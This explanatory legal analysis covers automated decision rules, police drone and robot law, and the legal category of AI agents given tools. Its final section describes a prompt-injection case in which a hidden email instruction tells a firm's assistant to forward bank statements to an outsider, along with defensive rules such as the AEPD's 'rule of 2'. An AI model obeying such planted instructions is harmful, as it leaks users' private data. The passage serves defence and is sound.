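The GDPR does not apply when police and other competent authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, applies instead, and each member state implements it in national law. Like the GDPR, it applies from the moment data is collected and requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Consent and contract are not exceptions. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

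The United Kingdom has moved further from the original Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Controllers may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase includes and which effects are significant. They could, for example, declare that automatically confining someone is a significant decision. British police have parallel rules for decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards in some circumstances, such as to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders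 the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

California's privacy regulator has issued narrower regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision", which means one about lending or other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Human review exempts a system only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The test applies to the business that uses the output to decide, so SCHUFA's defence might have been stronger in California. The regulations cover larger businesses but not cities or police forces. They also would not cover a private security system's decision to lock someone in, because that is not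 about any of the listed subjects.

| Law | Automated decisions covered | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Ban with three exceptions |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Adverse legal effect or significant effect | Ban unless a law authorises the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Legal or similarly significant effect | Permission with safeguards, and limits for sensitive data |
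| California's regulations | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | Permission with notice and often a right to opt out |

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 through COM(2025) 837. The proposal belongs to the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI but, unlike that regulation, is not yet law. It would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement of when controllers may take one. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

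AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. That seems overstated for the first change, because the same three exceptions would apply and any other automated decision of this kind would still be unlawful. The contract rule matters more, because a bank that could easily employ a loan officer may struggle today to show that automation is necessary, and the proposal would remove that difficulty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

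National governments have resisted at least part of the change. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, restored the wording about a right but seems to have kept the Commission's point about contracts. In June, the Council presidency's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the simplifications in its latest text, and Article 22 was not among them. It argued that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles.

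The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers its treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to automated decisions. The European Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and only then can the final negotiations begin. The current Article 22 applies in the meantime. Even the Commission's version would not change which decisions the article covers, only when they are lawful.

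### The five versions in the square

The data protection rules for the square depend on who runs the system and why. The national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive applies if the police run it to detect crime, and the GDPR applies if the owner of a shopping centre runs it. A city council could come under either, depending on its powers under national law.

In data protection law, the largest step is from an empty square to version 1, which records sound and video. The microphones will be particularly hard to justify because they can pick up private conversations. A detector that analyses sound on the spot and keeps only the seconds around a bang would be much easier to justify than one that records all day.

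Version 2, which alerts an operator to a gunshot, changes little under data protection law, because an alert about a noise is not a decision about a person. But if the software also marked someone on the screen as the probable shooter, and officers stopped that person nearly every time, the mark would itself be the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. The Court was interpreting Article 22 of the GDPR, not Article 11 of the police directive, but the two are similar enough to make this a serious argument.

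In versions 3 and 4, the drone collects more data, possibly including pictures of back gardens. The controller has to justify that extra collection and assess its risks, regardless of whether an operator or the software launches the drone. The launch alone probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply, though they could apply if the drone picks out one person and follows them.

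The rules on solely automated decisions ought to matter most for Version 5, which locks doors or blocks a path. If it locks a door because it has recognised a particular suspect, it takes a solely automated decision with a plainly significant effect. The police would need a law that authorises such a decision and gives the suspect access to human intervention, which would have to come within minutes to be useful.

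The rules apply less clearly if the system locks every door after any gunshot. It affects far more people but evaluates none of them, because it responds to a sound. A court might still apply the rules because the same microphones and cameras process everyone's data, but the confinement does not really depend on that data. Data protection law may therefore protect a single suspect better than a hundred bystanders. This follows naturally from the law's focus on the use of personal information, but it makes the law a poor source of general limits on machines that confine people.

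### Is the harm in collecting data or in using it?

People have long disagreed about whether collection or use deserves more weight as a trigger. The case for collection is that people lose control of a recording once it exists. A thief, a curious employee or a future government can use it in ways the collector never planned, and being recorded can deter protesters even if nobody uses the recording. The CJEU accepted a version of this argument in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications. It held that storing the records interfered with people's rights whether or not it had inconvenienced them.

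On the other side, *Big Data and Privacy*, a 2014 report by President Obama's council of science advisers, recommended that policy focus more on how people use data and less on how they collect it. The same footage can help someone find a lost child or stalk an adult, and nobody can foresee every use when the camera is switched on. Sensors are also so common that notifying people of collection is often a formality. The argument is especially strong for robots. A delivery robot has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, so a rule that discouraged collecting that data would make the robot more dangerous.

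The case for focusing on how data is used is convincing for a robot that analyses each image and discards it within a second, because very little remains for anyone to misuse. The case is weaker for a fixed camera that stores a month of footage, because even an owner who uses the recordings well can't promise that whoever obtains them later will do the same. The GDPR applies to both devices, but its limits on storage and on the amount of data give engineers a good reason to build the first kind.

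## Why does policing law separate watching from intervening?

Courts hold the police to one set of constitutional limits when they watch people and another when they stop or hurt them. These limits apply in addition to data protection law, which covers police and shop cameras in broadly similar ways. In the United States, both sets come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable "searches" and "seizures". In the European Convention on Human Rights, they come from separate articles. Article 8 protects private life, while Article 2 protects life and Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

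An officer can read someone's letters without using force, or knock someone down without learning anything about them, so it makes sense to have separate tests for watching and intervening. The division also suited the way police worked, because an officer who saw something suspicious had to decide what to do next, and a court could later examine that decision. When a machine detects something and responds within a second, there may be no such decision to examine.

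### When watching counts as a search

Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps at his home in Oregon. From a car in the street, they scanned the house with a thermal imager for a few minutes and found only that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search and normally needed a warrant, because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn about the inside of a home.

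In Kyllo v. United States, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a home from outside, even though the sensor was purely passive. The ruling matters for drones because many police models carry thermal cameras. But it covers only devices that are not in general public use, and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that clips onto a phone, so it may protect householders less and less.

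Police have more freedom to observe outdoors. In California v. Ciraolo (1986), the Court held that officers did not conduct a search when they flew over a fenced back garden at 1,000 feet and spotted marijuana with the naked eye. It reached the same result in Florida v. Riley (1989) for a helicopter at 400 feet. Police drones typically fly below that height and carry zoom lenses that show far more than those officers could see.

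Watching can also become a search if it lasts long enough. In United States v. Jones (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the tracker, but five justices thought tracking someone for that long would invade privacy even if police had attached nothing to the car. Carpenter v. United States (2018) built on their reasoning, and police now generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's past locations from the phone company.

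In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these cases to aircraft. Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to twelve hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot to and from a crime scene and work out who the person was. The court ruled against the programme by eight votes to seven, according to the ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*. The majority distinguished the programme from short-term tracking. Police can therefore probably use a drone to film one incident for twenty minutes without a warrant, but they may need one to film most of a city every day with a fleet and store the footage.

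Under Article 8, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with someone's private life. If so, the state must show that the interference had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In Glukhin v Russia (2023), a man rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and a week later used live facial recognition in the metro to find and arrest him. His offence was failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The Court found a violation of Article 8, stressing that he had been peaceful and endangered nobody. It treated the processing of his face as an interference in its own right, even though everything happened in public, where American search law often gives little protection.

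### When stopping someone counts as a seizure

The American definition of a seizure includes stopping someone with an obstacle. In Brower v. County of Inyo (1989), a man fleeing in a stolen car died when he hit a lorry that police had allegedly parked across the road behind a bend. The Supreme Court held that police seize a person when they stop them by "means intentionally applied", and that the lorry qualified, even though nobody had to make a decision at the moment of the crash.

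The Court contrasted this with an empty police car that rolls after its brake slips and pins a passer-by against a wall. The victim may have a negligence claim, but the police have not seized anyone. The same distinction applies easily to robots. If a police robot misidentifies a man and blocks his way as programmed, the police have seized him by mistake, and a court must decide whether the mistake was reasonable. If the robot's motor fails and it rolls over his foot, he will probably have to rely on negligence and product liability law.

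Once a seizure occurs, courts ask whether it was reasonable. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), a Memphis officer had shot a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect who was climbing a fence to escape, although the officer was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. The Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

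Graham v. Connor (1989) set the general test for police use of force. A diabetic man having an insulin reaction had hurried into a shop for orange juice, seen the queue and hurried out again. Police found this suspicious, and his foot was broken during the encounter. Courts must judge such force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, considering how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or fleeing. In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Court added that judges must consider the events that led up to the force, not only the last moments before it.

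The test is hard to apply to a machine because there may be no officer on the scene. Fear for one's own life justifies many police shootings, but it cannot justify force used by a remote pilot, who is in no danger, though a threat to other people can still justify it. If the software acts alone, a court would have to judge whoever chose its settings. Brower and Barnes suggest that American judges could do this, since under both cases courts consider what the police did beforehand, but neither case involved a machine that selected its own target.

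European law has a firmer basis for judging the planners. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for certain purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. In McCann v United Kingdom (1995), British soldiers had shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found that the authorities had violated Article 2 in how they planned and controlled the operation. The same reasoning could apply to an automatic weapon, because setting one up is almost entirely a matter of planning.

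Article 3 can cover quite minor force. In Bouyid v Belgium (2015), a slap in the face at a police station was enough, because nothing in the victim's conduct had made it strictly necessary. In Tali v Estonia (2014), the Court noted that pepper spray can have serious effects in a confined space and found that guards were not justified in using it on a prisoner when they had alternatives. A drone that sprays an irritant in a school corridor would raise a similar issue.

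### Between the two tests

Suppose a police drone with an ordinary camera picks out a man in the square and follows him home. It stays over public streets and films him for only twenty minutes, so an American court would probably not find a search. It does not touch him or block his way, so there is no seizure either. He may still feel pursued and change his route. Under California v. Hodari D. (1991), if the police order him through the drone's loudspeaker to stand still, they have seized him only if he obeys. A European court would be more likely to treat the pursuit as an interference with private life, especially if the police kept the recording.

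Sensor errors can also affect the legal test for intervening. The legality of a stop depends on what officers had reason to believe, and part of that belief may come from a machine. In United States v. Rickmon (2020), a federal appeals court compared an alert from a gunshot detector to an anonymous tip. It upheld the stop of a car near the reported shots, but it also relied on other facts, such as how soon the police arrived and how little traffic there was. A system that reacts to the alert alone lacks those supporting facts. A court also normally considers the detector's reliability only after the police have stopped someone.

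*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) sorts police uses of robots into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing. One drone could do several of these in a single flight, but a court usually has to rule on only one.

State legislatures have closed part of the gap for surveillance. At least 18 states require a warrant before police use drones for surveillance or evidence-gathering, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a brief by the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center, a research centre funded by the US Department of Justice. Ohio's House Bill 251 requires a warrant for a drone search whenever officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). This rule resembles the maxim in Bird v Holbrook that nobody may do indirectly what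 they may not do directly.

The brief cites the state laws as a sign of growing agreement that police drone use is a search under the Fourth Amendment. They do not establish that, because a legislature may require a warrant where the Constitution does not. The laws also commonly make an exception for threats to life, which will cover many of the emergencies police drones attend.

### How police drones get into the air

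Cities are still starting drone-as-first-responder programmes like Gwinnett County's, in which a drone often reaches an emergency before a patrol car. Tucson's police and fire departments expect their drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, a retired officer from Campbell, California, says the drone's box opens and the drone takes off and follows a pre-programmed route to the call.

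The Testing and Evaluation Center's brief distinguishes three kinds of drone launch: by a pilot beside the drone, by a pilot elsewhere using remote control, and automatically, usually after a signal from an external sensor such as a gunshot detector. Version 4 of the system in the square is the automatic kind. Other signals can also prompt a launch. Aerodome, a program now owned by the surveillance company Flock Safety, also connects to number plate readers and emergency call data. It can determine whether a call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. In Miami Beach, police were testing a feature that launches a drone towards an officer who requests backup, using the location of the officer's body camera.

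Companies also use "autonomous" in a weaker sense. With software from the drone maker BRINC, staff type in an address and the drone flies there by itself. This is version 3 with a better autopilot, because a person still decides to send the drone. Most programmes in the brief work roughly like that, with people monitoring the calls and deciding which ones need a drone, and even in Miami Beach most flights were manual.

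There is commercial pressure to use fewer operators per drone. In August, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, thinks agencies could expand without adding one operator for every drone. This is partly a sales pitch, but it's consistent with the waivers the FAA has been granting. Sensor-triggered launches exist in 2026, although a person still usually decides whether to start a flight.

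### Do the drones help?

The best evidence comes from a trial that the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the first randomised trial of such a programme. The trial covered 652 deployments between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, the pilot concluded that nobody needed to attend in person. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, presumably because officers had more time for them.

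A difference of nearly eight minutes is large, but flying accounts for only part of it. The pilots listened to emergency calls live and could launch before a dispatcher had processed them. Almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer, so the police might save some of that time by letting patrol officers hear the calls sooner. A drone that arrives in five minutes also cannot dress a wound, though some drones can carry a defibrillator or Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses.

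Police also argue that an early view prevents violence. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* says that officers who know what to expect have more time to decide what to do and are less likely to end up in a confrontation. In an example from Government Technology, a man seemed to be holding a gun, but when he lit a cigarette with it, the drone's camera showed that it was a novelty lighter. The drone may well have prevented a shooting, but this is a single story, and the results from Montgomery County concern speed and workload, not force.

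The San Francisco police planned another trial for the summer of 2026, in which pilots would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone to an eligible lower-priority call (Coles 2026, *Trial Phoenix*). The registered outcomes are waiting time, time to clear the call, how the call ended and officer safety, but not privacy, complaints or force against the public. Even a successful trial would therefore leave the main objections unanswered.

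In *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, Maftah (2026) advised Berkeley to reject its police department's drone proposal. The UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center, which produced the review for the city's police oversight board, accepts that drones respond faster but finds no good evidence that they help to solve crimes. Maftah compared San Francisco's clearance rates, meaning the share of crimes that police resolve, before and after the drones arrived. The yearly improvement grew by 0.6 percentage points in the categories where police used drones most, compared with 5.9 points in the comparison categories.

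That comparison is weak evidence, as Maftah partly acknowledges by calling it descriptive. Arson more than accounts for the comparison group's 5.9-point rise, because its clearance rate jumped from 9.2% to 27.1%. Without arson, the group's rate falls by 0.9 points, and the drone categories do slightly better. These data therefore do not show an effect in either direction.

Maftah's evidence on how the drones were used is more persuasive. San Francisco flew 78% of its drone missions for property crimes, although cities usually justify drones by citing emergencies. It also flew drones at public events, including Pride. Flights were concentrated in poorer districts with large minority populations. EFF adds that leaked footage from the same department showed drones watching innocent people for minutes without being noticed. Montgomery County shows that local governments can limit some of this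 surveillance. It publishes every flight path, does not record audio or use facial recognition, and has promised not to use the drones for patrols.

### How often is a gunshot alert right?

Automatic launches make the accuracy of the sensor much more important. In 2021 Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from ShotSpotter, the most widely used American gunshot detector, and found that police had documented evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. New York City's comptroller found in a 2024 audit that officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month, including 13% of 940 alerts in June 2023.

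The manufacturer has claimed 97% accuracy. The two sets of figures differ so much because the company counted an alert as correct unless the police reported an error, while the auditors counted only alerts that officers could confirm. Someone may fire into the air and leave before the police arrive, so an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. The true rate of correct alerts was probably somewhere between the two, and neither audit covers a detector that a city would buy in 2026.

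The older figures can still illustrate what automation would do. If New York had launched a drone after every alert in June 2023, it would have made 940 flights to reach about 120 confirmed shootings. Using unarmed drones might be an improvement, because a camera can check an empty street more safely than officers who arrive expecting a gunman. But about 800 flights would have passed over people's homes without leading to a confirmed shooting. That error rate would be intolerable if the same alerts locked doors or released an irritant.

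### Robots and drones with weapons

In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge and detonated the charge beside him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes this as the first time American police killed a suspect with a robot. Officers controlled the robot throughout, so it had almost no autonomy, and the law on police use of force applied as it would have to a rifle. The killing was probably lawful under Garner, because the man had shown that he would go on shooting. Critics worry more about cases that might follow, in which the threat is less obvious and a robot is readily available.

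AB 481, the California law on police equipment, classes remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles as military equipment, whether or not they are armed. Police therefore need their elected governing body to approve a policy for them in public. It is one of the few laws that attach a duty to the kind of machine itself. It does not forbid arming the machine, though. When the law brought the issue to San Francisco's supervisors in November 2022, they first voted eight to three for a policy that let robots use deadly force as a last resort. EFF had called the idea "spectacularly dangerous" and predicted that police would gradually use armed robots in more ordinary situations. Gizmodo reported that the supervisors reversed the decision a week later, after a public backlash.

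In June of the same year, Axon, the company that makes the Taser, had proposed a Taser-armed drone for stopping school shootings. Nine members of its ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Later, according to EFF, a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, using drones that can distract an attacker, crash into them or shoot irritants. EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen use stationary mannequins, and that a gunman firing at a small, fast drone may hit children running away behind it. Supporters could fairly reply that police may take several minutes to arrive, and the gunman would be shooting children in that time anyway. Nobody has tested the drones against a real attacker, so neither side knows how often they would help.

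EFF also criticises Skydio because Bry said it had been wrong to suggest that the company would stop the military from arming its drones. Although Bry wasn't talking about police, EFF is still right that a company can change its mind about a promise. A police department can also change its internal policy. The three policies that the Testing and Evaluation Center compared, from Montgomery County, Brookhaven and Chula Vista, all rule out weapons on drones.

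Some US states restrict armed drones, so Guariglia (2026) overstates the gap in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which says that American residents are realising they have no laws to protect them from armed police drones and robots. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, and Vermont forbids anyone to fit a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon. North Dakota's 2015 law prohibits only lethal weapons on police drones, so it does not rule out Tasers and pepper spray. Illinois also banned irritants and other non-lethal weapons in 2023. But all four laws concern aircraft, so none of them would cover a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

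Proposed laws covering ground robots differ mainly in whom they would bind. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians, a Massachusetts bill with exceptions for defence contractors and police bomb squads, and a stricter Montana proposal that would have included local police. A 2021 New York City bill, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, was aimed at the police and would have banned both armed robots and any robot use substantially likely to kill. The ban on lethal use is better drafted, because the Dallas robot had no weapon until officers improvised one.

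### The first seizure in the square

Versions 1 to 3 of the system in the square record, alert and propose, so they can raise questions about searches and privacy but not about force. Version 4 launches a drone without human approval, but force law still does not apply if the drone only watches. It would apply if the drone sprayed someone with pepper gel, even with a pilot at the controls.

Force law first applies at version 5, when a door or barrier stops someone from leaving. Under Brower this is a seizure, even though no officer was watching, because the city chose the lock as a means of stopping people. American courts would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to confine everyone to catch one person. In Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks set up to look for drugs, but said police could almost certainly use a suitably designed roadblock to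 catch a dangerous criminal fleeing by a particular route. A confirmed gunman might justify locking the exits for a few minutes, but an alert that officers can confirm only one time in eight probably would not.

European courts would look first to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty. In Austin v United Kingdom (2012), the Court found no deprivation of liberty when London police held a crowd inside a cordon for up to seven hours, because there was a real risk of serious injury and no milder measure would have worked. Officers had repeatedly tried to start letting people out. A lock that stays shut until someone resets it would be harder to defend, and if it trapped people with the gunman, the city would also have to answer under Article 2 for how it had planned the system. Doors that lock against entry but still open from the inside would avoid much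 of the problem, because people could shelter behind them and still leave.

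## Does giving a software agent tools change its legal category?

Drones and door locks act by moving something, while a software agent acts by calling tools, which are other programs it can operate, such as an email account, a calendar or a payment service. Whoever sets up the agent chooses its tools, and adding one may take only a few minutes.

Suppose a small construction firm in the EU buys an AI assistant for its email. At first the assistant only reads and summarises messages. Later the firm lets it draft replies, then send them, and finally pay invoices that arrive in the inbox. The language model can stay the same throughout.

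The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category under the AI Act. It reasons that the Act's definitions of models and systems already cover them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The firm's assistant is therefore an AI system at all four stages, though new tools can bring it under other rules.

### Reading the inbox

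Emails contain names, addresses and sometimes bank or health details, so the GDPR applies as soon as the assistant opens them. The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that protects the confidentiality of communications, also applies. Nannini and colleagues point out that it forbids intercepting or storing the content of messages without the consent of the "users concerned", unless a law authorises it, and that this rule applies independently of the GDPR. Because "users" is plural, people who write to the firm could argue that their consent is needed too.

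If the firm installs the assistant on its own computers, the Cyber Resilience Act probably applies as well. This EU law sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of them, and the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. An assistant that runs only as a web service may fall outside the law. Coverage depends on how the company supplies the software rather than on what the software can do.

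The AI Act adds little at this stage. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, with exceptions for standard editing help and some business uses. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

An assistant that only reads email can still be high-risk, for example if its provider intends it to rank job applications, which is a use listed in Annex III. The harder case is a general-purpose assistant whose provider does not mention recruitment. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that such a system is not high-risk, because the provider must specifically intend a high-risk use. They rely on Article 25, which covers people who give a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. That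 rule would be pointless if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

The Commission took a stricter view in its draft guidelines of May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This reading is compatible with Hacker and Holweg's argument, because Article 25 would still apply to customers who ignore a genuine exclusion. If the Commission keeps this approach, the assistant's category will depend more on whether its sales brochure mentions sorting CVs than on whether it has permission to send email.

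### Drafting and sending replies

Letting an agent draft replies changes almost nothing legally as long as an employee reads, corrects and sends each one. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) excluded messages that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" from this requirement. Being able to review them is not enough, so approving forty drafts without opening them probably does not satisfy the exception.

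The disclosure duty applies once the assistant sends replies itself. The Commission includes managing correspondence among the tasks that bring an agent under Article 50, and expects the agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

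Hacker and Holweg had reached the opposite conclusion in April. In their example, an agent fails to book through an automated reservation system and writes to the restaurant instead. They thought the agent did not have to identify itself, because the staff receive its output but do not interact with it in real time. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, do describe direct interaction as typically happening in real time or close to it. But they also list email as a means of interaction and say that a single exchange can be enough. The guidelines' reading seems better, because the staff may write back with a question and have the same reason to want to know who is behind the booking as they would in a chat.

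Article 50 therefore comes closer than most of the AI Act to attaching a duty to an act, because the duty towards the recipient begins when the software sends a message that no human has reviewed. The duty still depends on contact with a person, so no disclosure is required when an agent sends the same booking to another computer and nobody is meant to read it. Sending messages also does not make the assistant high-risk, so its provider has to identify it as AI but does not have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

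The Act's bans apply at every stage. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and notes that providers may need to build in safeguards. For example, an assistant that chases unpaid bills should not be able to identify confused or frightened customers and press them hardest.

### Paying invoices

Paying invoices has more immediate consequences than anything the assistant has done so far, but it doesn't change the assistant's category under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it also evaluates people's creditworthiness, which it can do without moving any money.

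Unlike the AI Act, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) distinguishes companies that only collect information from a customer's bank accounts from companies that initiate payments from them. Companies that only collect information must register but are exempt from most of the authorisation process, while those that initiate payments need full authorisation and at least €50,000 in initial capital. If the assistant's provider offers to start payments from the building firm's bank account, it may therefore need a licence that it did not need for reading invoices. It may avoid this by passing the instruction to a licensed payment company.

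Payments are one of the clearest cases in which the ability to act changes software's legal category, regardless of how much the software decides for itself. The reason is specific to payments, where a mistake or fraud can empty an account within seconds. The rule would be hard to extend to tools in general, because most of them do not connect to a regulated bank.

If the assistant pays the wrong supplier, the firm will probably bear the loss first. Hacker and Holweg explain that private law can attribute an electronic agent's statements to whoever deploys it, although the remedies for mistakes differ between EU countries. They cite a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate agent.

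The firm may then have difficulty recovering the money from the assistant's provider, except through their contract. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Nannini and colleagues conclude that strict liability would apply if a financial agent relied on stale data and caused a client a large loss. This seems to be a mistake, because the Directive compensates people for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. Calo described how American courts left a similar gap for early software.

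No general EU law appears to require a provider to show, before a sale, that an ordinary, low-risk assistant will pay the right people, which leaves a gap at this stage also. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover standalone software, and that the Cyber Resilience Act covers security but not harm that a product causes in normal use.

### Listing what an agent does

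Nannini and colleagues use examples like these to argue that three variables determine an agent's legal profile: its field of use, the kinds of external action it takes, and the people whose rights are at stake. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that can call tools, so it is hard to tell from the design which laws apply. Labels such as "copilot" or "agent" don't help either.

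They support this with a table linking actions to laws. The version below uses six of their examples and adds whether each law applies only because the agent changes something.

| What the agent does | Law | Must it change something for the law to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order and logs the conversation | GDPR | No |
| Reads smart-home sensors and recommends ways to save energy | Data Act, on access to data from connected devices | No |
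| Suggests diagnoses from patient notes | Medical Device Regulation | No |
| Writes code, as a program sold for installation | Cyber Resilience Act | No |
| Repairs an energy utility's control systems | NIS2, on cybersecurity in essential services | No, the utility is covered anyway |
| Demotes a post on a social platform | Digital Services Act | Yes, for the duty to give reasons |

Nannini and colleagues conclude that the legal trigger is always an agent's "external effects" and never its internal architecture. Their claim about architecture is more convincing than their claim about effects, because four of the six laws can apply to an agent that only reads or advises, and whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends partly on how the provider distributes the product.

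Their practical advice is better than the slogan. They tell providers to list every external action, as well as the data the agent handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would cover the diagnostic agent and the one that reads sensors. It would also show the building firm's provider that PSD2 becomes relevant at the fourth stage, which a description of the language model would not.

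The list is harder to complete for open-ended tools. "Send email" is one action with fairly predictable effects. A web browser lets an agent shop, publish, apply for a loan or delete an account, and a command line lets it do almost anything the computer allows. A provider of either tool can't foresee everything an agent will do with it, so the provider has to restrict the tool or assume that customers will use it in ways that make stricter laws apply.

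### Spain's "rule of 2"

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats the ability to act as important, though only in combination with other abilities. Under its guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), an organisation that adds an agent to its handling of personal data must carry out a new round of risk management. The AEPD points out that automated actions can create risks even when they are not decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For instance, an agent with permission to send email can send personal data to the wrong person.

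The guidance includes a "rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes input that nobody has checked.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It takes actions automatically.

The rule comes from computer security, where developers of the Chromium browser had an earlier rule of the same name. The programmer Simon Willison later described a "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, private data and external communication. In October 2025, Meta broadened external communication to include any change of state.

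A stranger could send the building firm an email with a hidden instruction to forward its recent bank statements to an outside address. The firm's assistant may obey, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary content as the same kind of text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack works only if the assistant can read the stranger's email, open the statements and send them, so removing any one of these abilities stops it.

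The AEPD's own example is an agent that replies to email automatically. The AEPD says nobody should allow such an agent to read messages from anyone, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and act by itself, all at the same time. The building firm could fix this by having an employee approve each action, cutting off access to sensitive files, or admitting only messages whose safety it can guarantee. The last option is difficult in practice, because a criminal may have taken over a regular supplier's account.

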